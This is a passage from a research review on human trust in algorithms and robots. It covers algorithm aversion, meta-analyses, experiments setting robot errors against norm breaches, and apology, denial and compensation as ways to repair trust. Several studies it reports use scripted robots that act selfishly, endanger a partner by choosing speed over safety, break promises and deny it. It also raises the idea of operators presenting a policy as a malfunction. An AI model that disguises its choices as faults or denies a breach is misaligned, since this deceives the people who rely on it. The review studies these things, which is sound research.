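Not every experiment finds that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes. Participants in Rieger and colleagues' X-ray task forgave the supposed AI and the supposed humans to the same degree. One difference is that the advice in that experiment became perfect again, whereas the airline model remained imperfect. People may find it easier to forgive a temporary run of errors than a constant error rate, even a low one.

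Another explanation is that people want a chance of being exactly right. Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes experiments in which he and Soaham Bharti, a doctoral student there, found that people are most sensitive to the first units of error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by two feels larger than the difference between missing by ten and missing by twelve.

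This can lead people to prefer a worse forecaster. Suppose, for example, that people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm that always misses by 4 causes 2 units of displeasure each time. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half causes 0 or about 3.2 units, for an average of 1.6. People who feel this way will prefer the human, even though the human's average error is 5 and the algorithm's is 4.

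People's preference for their own forecasts should grow stronger when the outcome is harder to predict, because even the best possible algorithm will then rarely be exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti varied the amount of uncertainty and found that as it increased, more participants chose their own forecasts, including people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit the 2015 results very well. In the larger airline study, participants in every group that gave an answer thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among people who believed this, watching the model reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

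It is also unclear how well the idea applies outside forecasting. Chicago Booth's article suggests that believing humans occasionally make perfect decisions could delay the adoption of self-driving cars. But a perfect left turn has no extra benefit for a driver, and bad errors on the road injure people. Someone who hardly cares whether a sales forecast misses by ten or twelve may care a great deal whether a car stops two feet too late.

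### What the pooled studies show

By 2025 there were enough experiments for several large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They report differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It argues that people choose between AI and a human based on whether they think the AI is more capable and whether they think the task calls for treating them as an individual. Where people see AI as more capable and don't need personal treatment, they prefer it by a small margin (d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they prefer humans by a larger margin (d = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and dating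 a painting as examples of tasks where people tend to favour AI.

This is mildly encouraging for delivery robots. Delivering a meal requires little personal treatment, and the meta-analysis found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms. But appreciation was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so favourable questionnaire answers may overstate how many people will use the robots.

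In a study of consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The effects varied so much that a new study in a comparable setting could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to strong appreciation (0.78). They describe consumer resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artefact of how researchers study it. In recent years, people's cognitive responses to AI, as opposed to their feelings and behaviour, have come close to neutral.

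Meta-analyses of this kind are only indirect evidence on whether errors drive people away. They mostly measure whether people prefer AI or humans for a given task, not how that preference changes after a failure. An error might change the preference by lowering perceived capability. If a mistake persuades people that a machine is less capable than a human, the task moves from the group where people favour AI to the group where they don't. On the figures above, their preference would shift by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But this estimate comes from comparing different studies, and nobody has shown that a single error moves people that far.

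### Giving people some control

Aversion falls sharply when people can alter the algorithm's answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. They told everyone that a statistical model was available and that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% used the model. That share rose to 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% among those who could overrule ten of the twenty forecasts.

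Participants who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. Their changes may have made some forecasts worse, but they still did better overall than people who had faced the all-or-nothing choice, because far more of them used the model. In a later study, the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference to how many people used the model. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts didn't lose confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to keep using it.

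People seem to want some say in the result more than they want to improve it. The kind of say matters, though, since in the replication of the airline task, letting people choose which four of five facts the model would use had no effect on their willingness to rely on it. *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control* repeated the test of adjustable forecasts, but it only partly confirmed the benefit and ran into reproducibility problems. The jump from 32% to 76% is therefore best read as what is possible in favourable conditions.

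The airline replication also found that time pressure made people more willing to use a model they had seen err. With only twelve seconds per decision, 56% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could take their time. Time pressure lowered their confidence in themselves but didn't raise their confidence in the model, which again suggests that some aversion to algorithms is really attachment to one's own judgement.

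### Letting people watch it improve

People in the 2015 studies thought humans were much better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief would make it reasonable to treat a human error as temporary and a machine error as permanent. If people reason this way, an algorithm that visibly improves should keep more of its users.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people who imagined managing a call centre and predicted the number of calls on a given day, using information such as recent sales and the day of the week. Some saw an adviser's estimates during eight practice rounds, while others first saw the adviser in the final round, when accuracy earned a bonus. Participants were told that the adviser was either an industry expert or prediction software. During practice, the adviser's errors either stayed about the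 same size or started large and shrank. The table shows how far people moved towards the adviser's estimate in the final round, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| What participants had seen | Human expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors that did not shrink | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Errors that shrank with practice | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Software that kept making errors had far less influence than software people hadn't yet seen at work. Software that improved made up most of the difference, even though its average error in practice was larger than that of the software that didn't improve (6.3% against 5.5%). Its error started at 12% and fell over the practice rounds. By the last round the two were equally accurate, so participants were responding to whether the errors were shrinking rather than to their size.

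The evidence is less decisive about whether people treat software worse than humans. The gap between 64.2% and 39.9% was only marginally significant because answers varied so much within each group. The gap between 58.0% and 74.6%, in the software's favour, wasn't significant. The experiment gives firmer evidence that software loses influence after persistent errors and keeps more of it when people can see progress.

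This finding could be useful to operators, since software updates do make fleets better. But people on the street can't see an update. Berger and colleagues' participants saw eight estimates in a row, each followed by the right answer, and had to stay until the end. A customer who gives up after the first cold meal will never see the later improvement, which is the problem Denrell and March described.

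### From one algorithm to public decisions

In all of these experiments, people judged the same algorithm they had watched. In Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* studies, one algorithm's failure lowered expectations of another. These studies come closer to a single damaging event, because participants read about just one failure. The extra damage to algorithms disappeared when a human made the final decision. As with adjustable forecasts, people were more comfortable with an imperfect algorithm when a person could overrule it.

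In August 2020, England abandoned an algorithm for grading students four days after they received their results. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, calculated A-level grades with a formula that used teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. On 13 August, students learned that about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. After protests, the authorities announced on 17 August that students would receive their teachers' grades unless the calculated ones were higher. This reversal is poor evidence of algorithm aversion. Thousands of students received disappointing results on the same morning, so there was no single error to overreact to. They also stood to gain from the change, whatever they thought of algorithms. And many of them objected less to the formula's inaccuracy than to its unfairness,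 because a strong pupil could lose a grade over the results of earlier pupils at the same school.

The laboratory experiments leave out almost everything that made the exam grades a public dispute. Each participant chose alone between two ways of trying to be accurate. The model treated nobody unfairly, and its errors affected no bystanders. Nobody could organise a protest or ask a regulator to step in, so participants could reject the algorithm only by avoiding it. In the first MBA study, doing so cost them an average of forty cents.

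## Experiments that set norm breaches against performance errors

The forecasting experiments involved only errors. Few experiments with robots compare an error with a norm breach that causes equal harm, partly because the question is fairly new. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) noted that research on trust in automation had so far considered only failures of competence.

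### The same loss, with or without a gain for the robot

In 2021, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues proposed a search game designed so that a robot's performance errors and norm breaches would do the team equal harm. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes the rules. A player and a robot search a grid for hidden targets over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score. A red circle takes 100 points from the team and benefits nobody. A pink triangle also takes 100 points from the team, but adds 100 to the individual score of whoever collects it. Collecting red circles is therefore a performance error, while collecting pink triangles is a norm breach, because the robot gains at the team's expense.

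The player can't watch the robot search. After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's points to the team's score or discard them, and only then sees what the robot collected. The decision measures trust, and what the player sees afterwards can affect the next decision. At the end, players also fill in Malle and Ullman's trust questionnaire.

About 100 people played the game online. Trivedi and colleagues report that players reacted differently to the two kinds of failure and that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust, but they call these results preliminary and don't report how much trust players lost. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues published the full study in 2024 and concluded that the moral violation damaged trust more than the equally harmful performance violation.

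Players may have discarded the selfish robot's score more often to protect the team's points. A robot that hits red circles by mistake might do better next time, but one that gains from pink triangles seems likely to keep collecting them. The game doesn't show how much of the difference came from such predictions and how much from disapproval.

The stakes were also low. The researchers paid players $4 for finishing, so losing a point probably cost them no money. Players also had to remember what each shape did to two scores. Anyone who forgot would have seen only that the robot had lost the team 100 points, which would make the two failures look more alike than they were. Trivedi and colleagues built a three-dimensional version set in an office, partly to solve this problem. It replaces the shapes with fire extinguishers, fires and life potions, whose effects are easier to guess.

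### One explosion, two explanations

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues object that much of the research on robots' moral failures asks people to imagine a selfish robot, which is slightly odd because a robot has no use for points. They argue that a real robot is more likely to harm someone because its designers put one goal ahead of another, such as speed ahead of safety.

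Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, took part in a military simulation that resembled a video game. Each student carried out two missions, searching an area for enemy troops as quickly and thoroughly as possible. A partner led the way and warned of explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both on-screen characters.

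The missions followed the same sequence. The partner first guided the student safely round an explosive, and the student rated its ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. After the partner's next instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm, and the student rated the partner again. The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission it said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, the partner also admitted that it had exposed the student to danger. After one more instruction, the student rated the partner a final time.

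| Partner's explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failed | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Sensor failed | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Sensor failed | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Chose speed | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | −1.3 |
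| Chose speed | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | −0.9 |

The second set of ratings, which students gave before they knew the reason for the explosion, was almost the same in both missions. Ratings of ability had fallen by about twice as much as those of benevolence or integrity, so without an explanation students seem to have seen the explosion mainly as a failure of skill. After the partner blamed its sensor, ratings of benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After it said it had chosen speed, the integrity rating barely changed and the benevolence rating fell further. The explosion was the same in both missions, so the difference in these later ratings came from the explanation.

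The two failures in this experiment closely resemble those of two robots that block a ramp, one because its battery is flat and the other because its operator programmed it to wait there. The results suggest that people who learn the reason will judge the second robot more harshly, even if both keep a woman in the road for two minutes.

These results offer less support for Reeder and Brewer's idea that a single lapse is stronger evidence about character than about skill. The norm-breaching choice lowered ratings of benevolence by 1.3 points and integrity by 0.9, while the performance error lowered ratings of ability by 1.0. The choice did more damage overall because it left all three ratings low, whereas the error left only ability low.

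Kox and colleagues expected the choice to restore students' belief in the partner's ability, since a partner that takes a calculated risk may still be competent. They expected the admission about the sensor to hinder that recovery. But students' belief in the partner's ability ended up at about the same level in both cases. Some students seem to have treated the sensor as separate from the partner and blamed only the sensor, whether the partner was a robot or a soldier.

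Some of the gap in moral ratings may come from the wording. The partner that blamed its sensor also said it had failed to advise the student correctly, which sounds like an apology. The partner that chose speed did not admit any failure. It also had not revealed its priorities until halfway through the mission, so students may have rated it lower for hiding them. Kox and colleagues suggest testing whether people object less when they know a robot's priorities in advance.

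But the choice was a mild breach, because the partner wasn't selfish or malicious and the students' orders had told them to be quick. Soldiers might have objected less than the students did, since they may have learned to put the mission ahead of their own safety. Most pedestrians haven't accepted such a mission, so they might object more.

The low moral ratings didn't clearly lead students to reject the partner. They liked it significantly less after the choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.5 for both kinds of partner after the choice, compared with 2.8 for the soldier and 3.2 for the robot after the error. A sample of 44 could easily miss a real difference of this size. Students also couldn't show distrust through their actions, because the experimenters had told them to stay close to the partner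 throughout.

### Robots that cheat, push in or turn on a teammate

In other experiments, robots misbehave more openly, but most of these studies compare the misbehaviour with good conduct rather than with an equally harmful error. Such comparisons can show that a breach damages trust, but not whether it does more damage than an error would.

In Frazier and colleagues' online experiment, the robot that jumped a queue or crowded someone in a lift scored lower than the polite robot on both kinds of trust, with the larger gap on moral trust. The 122 viewers disagreed more about the moral items, so the two gaps are closer when measured in standard deviations, at roughly 0.9 and 0.8.

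The viewers may have taken the rudeness partly for incompetence. They rated the rude robot as less aware of its behaviour than the polite one (4.88 against 5.83 out of 7) and its behaviour as less intentional (5.41 against 6.14). A robot that pushes into a queue may look unable to tell where the queue ends. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Frazier and colleagues describe, people who played rock-paper-scissors against a robot credited it with more of a mind when it cheated. This may be because cheating helps the robot win, which makes it harder to mistake for clumsiness, whereas a robot that stops on a ramp gains nothing that a passer-by can see.

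Good manners may make up for some errors. Frazier and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Parasuraman and Miller in which participants did a flight-simulation task with a computer that was either patient or interrupted them. Good manners could compensate for the computer's low reliability. This fits the idea that people judge machines by their conduct as well as their results, although interrupting someone is a much milder breach than endangering them.

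*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* reports a small experiment in which a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall described or mimed words for a person to guess, and the person could win or lose a chocolate. After three cooperative sections, the robot became mean or started playing against its partner. The change in performance trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't show that a breach leaves performance trust intact. The breach always followed a section in which the robot explained its own weaknesses, which may have already lowered performance trust.

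*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) measured retaliation, which is closer to rejection. A robot broke a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game, then presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied the failure. Among the 82 participants, those who heard the integrity version together with a denial were more likely to retaliate against the robot. As in Kox and colleagues' experiment, people reacted differently to the same act depending on how the robot accounted for it. Because the retaliation followed the combination of the integrity version and a denial, the result doesn't show that people punish every failure of integrity more than a failure of competence.

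The seriousness of a breach may affect moral judgement more than trust, so people may withdraw trust from a machine over a range of breaches that they don't consider equally wrong. In the first study in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants read about an AI teammate that recommended either ethical or unethical actions. The unethical recommendations affected both participants' trust in the teammate and their judgements of how ethical it was. Those judgements also depended on which principle the teammate had violated, but trust did not.

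### A money game in which blunders did more damage

The main evidence against the claim that norm breaches do more damage than performance errors comes from a US Air Force project. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a series of experiments with 953 participants online and 204 in person. They played for money, starting with $25 online or $50 in person, and kept whatever they had at the end.

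Each participant acted as a banker who lent money to a partner called the runner. The runner moved through a virtual maze collecting boxes, earned money from them and sent some of it back. In most versions the banker could lend between $1 and $7 a round. The runner's actions were prerecorded, but the banker didn't know this. The runner did well and kept its promises for two rounds, failed in the third and fourth, and did well again in the fifth.

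In the failed rounds, the banker always got back half of the loan ($2.50 on a loan of $5), and only the apparent reason varied. In the ability version, the runner bumped into buildings and wandered through areas with no boxes. In the integrity version, it collected as many boxes as before but kept most of the money. In the benevolence version, it went mainly for red boxes, whose earnings it couldn't share with the banker.

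Alarcon first compared the three versions online, using only supposedly human runners. The blunders lowered ratings of the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity more than either form of selfishness did, and bankers also lent less afterwards. The two forms of selfishness, keeping the money and collecting red boxes, had about the same effect.

Surprisingly, a runner who couldn't find the boxes seemed less honest than one who kept the banker's money. This may be because the blunders were easier to see. The banker watched from above as the runner hit the buildings, but never learned how much the runner had earned. A low payment from a runner who had collected plenty of boxes was suspicious but didn't prove dishonesty. Bankers in the benevolence version also had to remember what the colours meant. Alarcon suspected that some had forgotten, and added a reminder in later experiments.

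The experiment therefore equalised the financial harm but not how clear the failure was. Kox and colleagues avoided this problem by having the partner state its reason outright. On the street, breaches are often harder to establish than errors. Anyone can see a robot drive into a lamp post, but it may take a journalist or a regulator to find out that an operator knew about a fault. Breaches that nobody can confirm may therefore do less damage than visible errors.

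A banker's decision to lend money to a runner also depends mostly on the runner's perceived skill. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues suggest in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* that the game may lead people to concentrate on performance. A banker needs a runner who can find boxes, but a bystander mainly needs a delivery robot to stay out of the way and may not care whether it can find an address. The game may therefore predict customers' reactions better than bystanders' reactions.

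An experiment with 44 people used the same three versions and paired each person with either a human or Nao, a small humanoid robot. Ratings of ability fell furthest after the blunders. The type of failure had no significant effect on loans or on ratings of benevolence or integrity, and people rated a runner who had blundered as about as unkind and dishonest as one who had kept their money.

That doesn't establish that the three failures do equal damage. The study had 44 participants, only about fourteen for each type of failure. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more, over twice the size that researchers conventionally call medium. Alarcon and colleagues describe the sample as underpowered. The study also comes from the same project as the larger set of experiments, so it shouldn't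 count as independent confirmation.

Alarcon's two accounts of how participants behaved in a later experiment in the project, also run in person, are hard to reconcile. He says in one passage that bankers reduced their loans by about the same amount after every type of failure, and in another that the ability failure affected their loans most. Under either account, the money game provides no evidence that people withdraw cooperation faster after a breach than after an error.

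### Judging machines by outcomes and people by intentions

The same experiments tested whether people forgive humans more readily than robots, and the results conflict. In person, the robot lost more trust than the human after blundering or collecting red boxes, but online the human lost more trust overall. When the runner kept the money, people judged the human and the robot similarly in both settings. Alarcon and colleagues' smaller study found no clear difference in ratings, although people lent more to the robot than to the human after the failures.

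Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot partners either. But they had deliberately made the two similar, and students rated even the human soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.2 for the robot. Their judgement might have been different for a soldier who could really have died in the explosion. Alarcon and colleagues' comparison was uneven because the robot sat on the participant's desk, moving and making sounds, while the human partner was out of sight in another room.

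Some people seem to hold robots to a stricter standard. In one of Alarcon's online experiments, people with a stronger all-or-none belief about automation saw the robot as significantly less benevolent after a failure. Earlier research had linked this belief mainly to performance. If the result holds up, people who expect machines to be perfect may also be quicker to think that a faulty machine doesn't care about them.

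According to Kox and colleagues, Hidalgo and others concluded from a series of experiments that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by outcomes. Kox and colleagues also describe a study of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone pulls a lever to send it towards a smaller group. Participants blamed a human for pulling the lever but blamed a robot for not pulling it. They seemed to want the robot to minimise deaths.

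In Kox and colleagues' study, the robot's explosion had the same outcome in both missions, but students judged its choice more harshly than its error. This counts against the claim that people judge machines only by outcomes. The findings may be compatible if people rely on outcomes when a machine's reasons are unclear, but consider its reasons when they hear them. The students heard the robot's explanation, whereas people who encounter robots on the pavement rarely hear one.

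People also seem to be less outraged by some breaches when a machine commits them. The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that sex discrimination in hiring caused less moral outrage when the discrimination came from an algorithm rather than a human, and that people saw the algorithms as less driven by prejudice. This "outrage deficit" is a serious problem for the assumption that the public will be especially angry with a machine that breaks a norm.

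The outrage deficit, people's weaker anger at a biased algorithm than at a biased manager, doesn't settle whether breaches do more damage than errors, because it compares a machine with a person. People could still be much angrier with a biased algorithm than with one that makes random mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to compare a biased algorithm with an unbiased one that wrongly rejected just as many good candidates. The deficit may also be smaller for robots in public places, where the harm is physical and people can see it without studying statistics.

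### How blame can pass to the operator

If a robot's choices embody its developers' values, as Kox argues, people who see a choice behind its behaviour may look for the person who made that choice. Kox and colleagues give the example of security robots that patrol car parks to deter break-ins. Such a robot can work perfectly and still intrude on people's privacy, because its designers have put security first. Kox and colleagues argue that people may then distrust the companies that built and deployed the robot, as well as the robot itself. Their experiment did not test this, since they asked participants only about the partner.

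Some evidence suggests that people hold robots less responsible than humans. Alarcon cites a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues in which people blamed a robot for a mistake, but less than they would have blamed a person. Some of the rest of the blame may go to the operator, as in the research Manoli and colleagues cite on service robots and the firms that use them. But it may also disappear. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold an organisation responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee.

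People may blame the operator more readily when they can easily identify a human decision behind the breach. If an algorithm picks up a bias from old hiring records, it's hard to say when anyone chose to discriminate. A decision is much easier to identify if a manager approved a rule that makes robots wait on ramps, or kept a fleet running after learning of a fault. Some students in Kox and colleagues' study excused the partner by blaming its sensor. An operator can make the same excuse for a new fault, but it can't blame the equipment for a policy it chose.

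The experiments that compare errors with breaches can't test this directly, because their robots had no operators. Participants could refuse a robot's points or lend it less money, but they had no company to complain to or permit to oppose. Researchers could add a company and a permit by repeating Kox and colleagues' comparison with a delivery robot. Some participants would learn that its sensor had failed, and others that the company had programmed it to wait on the ramp. All would then say whether they would use the robot, whether they trusted the company and whether the city should let the service continue.

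## Experiments on winning trust back

In Kox and colleagues' simulation, a few words about a weak sensor restored ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels. Attempts at trust repair usually achieve much less. Esterwood and Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 experiments on robots, with 3,763 participants, in the 2025 meta-analysis *Repairing Trust in Robots?* On average, attempting repair restored only marginally more trust than making no attempt, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). Apologies and explanations worked best.

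In a typical experiment, a robot works well for long enough to earn some trust, then fails. It might apologise to some participants and stay silent with others, and everyone then rates their trust in it again. Suppose trust averages 6 out of 7 before the failure, then 4.2 among people who heard nothing and 4.4 among people who heard the apology. The apology has raised trust by 0.2 points compared with silence, but trust is still 1.6 points below its original level. A researcher could accurately report either that the apology helped or that it failed to restore trust.

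Esterwood told Hindi that the average effect was statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful." Chance alone would rarely produce a significant effect, but a large enough sample can detect a tiny one. In a single experiment with all 3,763 people, half with a repair and half without, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations would have been significant. That is about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale where ratings typically vary by about a point. A change that small is unlikely to bring back a customer who has stopped ordering from a robot.

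### Why the studies disagree

The average effect could also be this small because repairs work well in some circumstances and backfire in others. In *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Nagy (2023) uses reviews by Esterwood and Robert to sort earlier studies by their findings. The table shows the number of studies under each heading; one study of explanations appears under two.

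| Strategy | Repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Damaged trust | Depended on something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Explanation | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Explanations seem to work poorly here, although the meta-analysis ranks them among the best strategies. Small samples could explain some of the conflict. If a repair raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 40 people in each group would detect the improvement only about one time in seven.

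According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think the strategies also work in different ways: apologies encourage forgiveness, explanations inform people, promises help people forget by turning their attention to the future, and denials misinform people.

The content of a message may matter as much as its type. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that had made a wrong delivery could say that it had mixed up the room numbers, or it could explain at greater length that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had since cleaned the lens. The longer explanation gives people a reason to expect fewer mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* summarises research by LeMasurier and colleagues, which found that detailed explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements.

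It may be reasonable to give an apology little weight. In the 2% case of the earlier calculation, a resident put the chance that the operator was careless at 51% after one blocked ramp. Suppose that 90% of careful operators and 80% of careless ones would have their robots apologise. Hearing the apology should lower her estimate only to about 48%. If the operator instead published its fault records, which 90% of careful operators but only 10% of careless ones would do, her estimate should fall to about 10%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an apology restores little trust when careless operators would offer one almost as often as careful ones.

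### Several failures in a row

Esterwood and Robert also tested repeated failures by having 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes. They compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, according to UMSI's *Robot* (2023), an account from their own school. None of the four fully restored trust after three mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). Esterwood advised that a robot should master a new task before trying to win back anyone's trust.

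This result is less bleak than it sounds, because a robot that makes three mistakes during a short task is unreliable, and people have good reason to trust it less. *When Robots Say No* (2025) raises another difficulty with experiments of this kind, which is that trust may not have time to recover between failures.

Later failures may also do less damage than the first. *Oops, I Did It Again* reports an experiment in which 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot worked properly on the first puzzle but failed on the second, fourth and sixth, either freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, but did not fall significantly further after the second or third. However, the failures were harmless, and the researchers had warned participants to expect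 minor errors.

Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw three different ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point. People who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third. These results only weakly support the idea that different failures might suggest the whole robot is unsound, whereas a repeated fault is at least predictable.

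The robot's response made a clearer difference. It either carried on as if nothing had happened; said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and invited the person to fix it; or named the exact mistake, apologised and corrected the problem where it could. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, both kinds of acknowledgement led to higher trust than silence. Neither helped significantly after a freeze, perhaps because the robot had already started moving again and there was nothing left to fix.

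The vague acknowledgement worked about as well as the exact one, which is useful because a robot often can't diagnose its own fault. But every acknowledgement came with an apology, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A robot on a kerb ramp has a harder problem than the tangram robot, because it may not have detected the woman in the wheelchair at all, and then it can't acknowledge that it is blocking her way.

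Promises are riskier than apologies because a later failure can break them. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. It also cites one by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot failed again after promising to improve, and trust fell further than when the robot had said nothing about its first failure. An operator whose robots will probably block another ramp should therefore be careful about promising that they won't.

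### Apologising for a breach

Apologising for a norm breach has a drawback that apologising for an error does not, because it confirms that the breach took place. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the accountant, participants trusted her more after an apology than after a denial if she was accused of incompetence, but more after a denial if she was accused of dishonesty.

Sebo and colleagues used their game with the promise-breaking robot to test whether the same was true of machines. Each participant played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it in the third round. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like incompetence, or celebrated, which made it look deliberate. After the round, it either apologised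 or denied pressing the button.

In the next round, participants received a power-up of their own and could freeze Echo in return. The table shows how many did.

| Echo's reaction | Echo apologised | Echo denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Celebrated | 30% | 60% |

Participants gave up points to retaliate, since freezing Echo earned them about 58 points on average, compared with about 90 for the other available power-up. Some said afterwards that they had wanted to get back at the robot. Unlike a trust rating, these choices are evidence that people will give something up to punish a machine.

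Within a few minutes, though, the deliberate breach no longer drew more retaliation than the apparent accident. Participants had two more chances to freeze Echo, in the sixth and ninth rounds. The published averages imply that people who had seen it celebrate froze it about 19% of the time, compared with about 21% for people who had heard it say it had pressed the wrong button.

Trust ratings at the end of the game did not follow the same pattern as retaliation. Trust was highest, at 3.54 out of 7, among people who heard Echo apologise for hitting the wrong button. It was 2.73 when Echo denied the same mistake and 2.88 when it apologised after celebrating. People who heard Echo celebrate and then deny the act had been the most likely to retaliate, but their trust was not significantly lower than anyone else's. The ratings broadly resembled Kim and colleagues' results, although the advantage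 of denying a deliberate breach was not significant.

An apology also made some people more certain that Echo had lied to them. Among those who had seen it celebrate, average agreement that it had lied was 6.50 out of 7 after an apology and 5.05 after a denial. This fits the idea that an apology removes any remaining doubt about a breach.

The findings on denial may therefore seem to conflict because people began with different amounts of doubt about guilt. Kim and colleagues' participants heard an accusation that might have been false, whereas Echo's opponents had just watched it celebrate. Nagy likewise concludes from earlier research that denial suits failures of integrity only if people don't already think the accused is guilty. Kim and colleagues also found that a denial later exposed as a lie left people with less trust than an apology would have. On a street where many people can film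 with their phones, an operator can seldom count on doubt about what its robot did. It may have more room to deny what its managers knew, but a lie about that would also do the most damage if exposed.

Other research offers little support for denial as a way to repair trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed in competence or integrity. Zhang et al. cite research in which denial sometimes did worse than no attempt at repair.

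### Offering to make up for it

Fewer of these experiments test compensation. Nagy compared it with apology, denial, explanation and silence in an online game where a participant and a robot called Pepper searched a maze for coins. Both had to contribute coins for the team to score anything. Pepper cooperated for three rounds. In the remaining four, it either found no coins (the error) or found some and kept them (the breach). The team scored zero for the round either way, so both did the same harm.

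*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a journal article on this comparison, reports that the selfish robot lost more moral trust and that people were less willing to work with it again. Nagy found no difference in performance trust. This is some of the better evidence that a breach does more damage than an equally harmful error, although, as with the pink triangles, people may have expected the selfishness to continue.

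Compensation was the most effective repair. It raised trust and willingness to collaborate, and reduced discomfort. Pepper's compensation seems to have consisted only of words, though. The robot offered to share some points or find extra coins, but its scores followed the same script whatever it said. People may have responded to the offer because it acknowledged their loss. This isn't a good reason for operators to make empty offers, since the game lasted only seven rounds and people had little time to become cynical.

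The comparison also put explanations at a disadvantage. One of the selfish robot's explanations was that it had found a lot of coins and wanted to keep them, which few people would find reassuring even if it was honest. The groups were also small, with only 14 people hearing a selfish robot explain itself and 14 hearing it deny what it had done.

People respond differently to attempts to repair trust. Nagy describes research by Lee and colleagues in which a robot waiter's apology pleased customers who valued a good relationship with the service, while compensation worked better for customers who mainly wanted their order. *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that people who trust others readily were more receptive to apologies. In Sebo and colleagues' game, 20 of the 82 participants felt they had promised Echo not to freeze it, and 90% of those 20 never froze it, even though Echo had broken its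 own promise. A person who already distrusts a robot company may be much harder to win over than the average participant.

If, as these findings suggest, people forgive errors more easily than choices, an operator can gain by describing a policy as a malfunction. Sebo and colleagues warn against designing robots to do this, because it would mislead people about what the machine can do and is likely to do next. The deception would also be another breach if anyone discovered it.

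### When to say it

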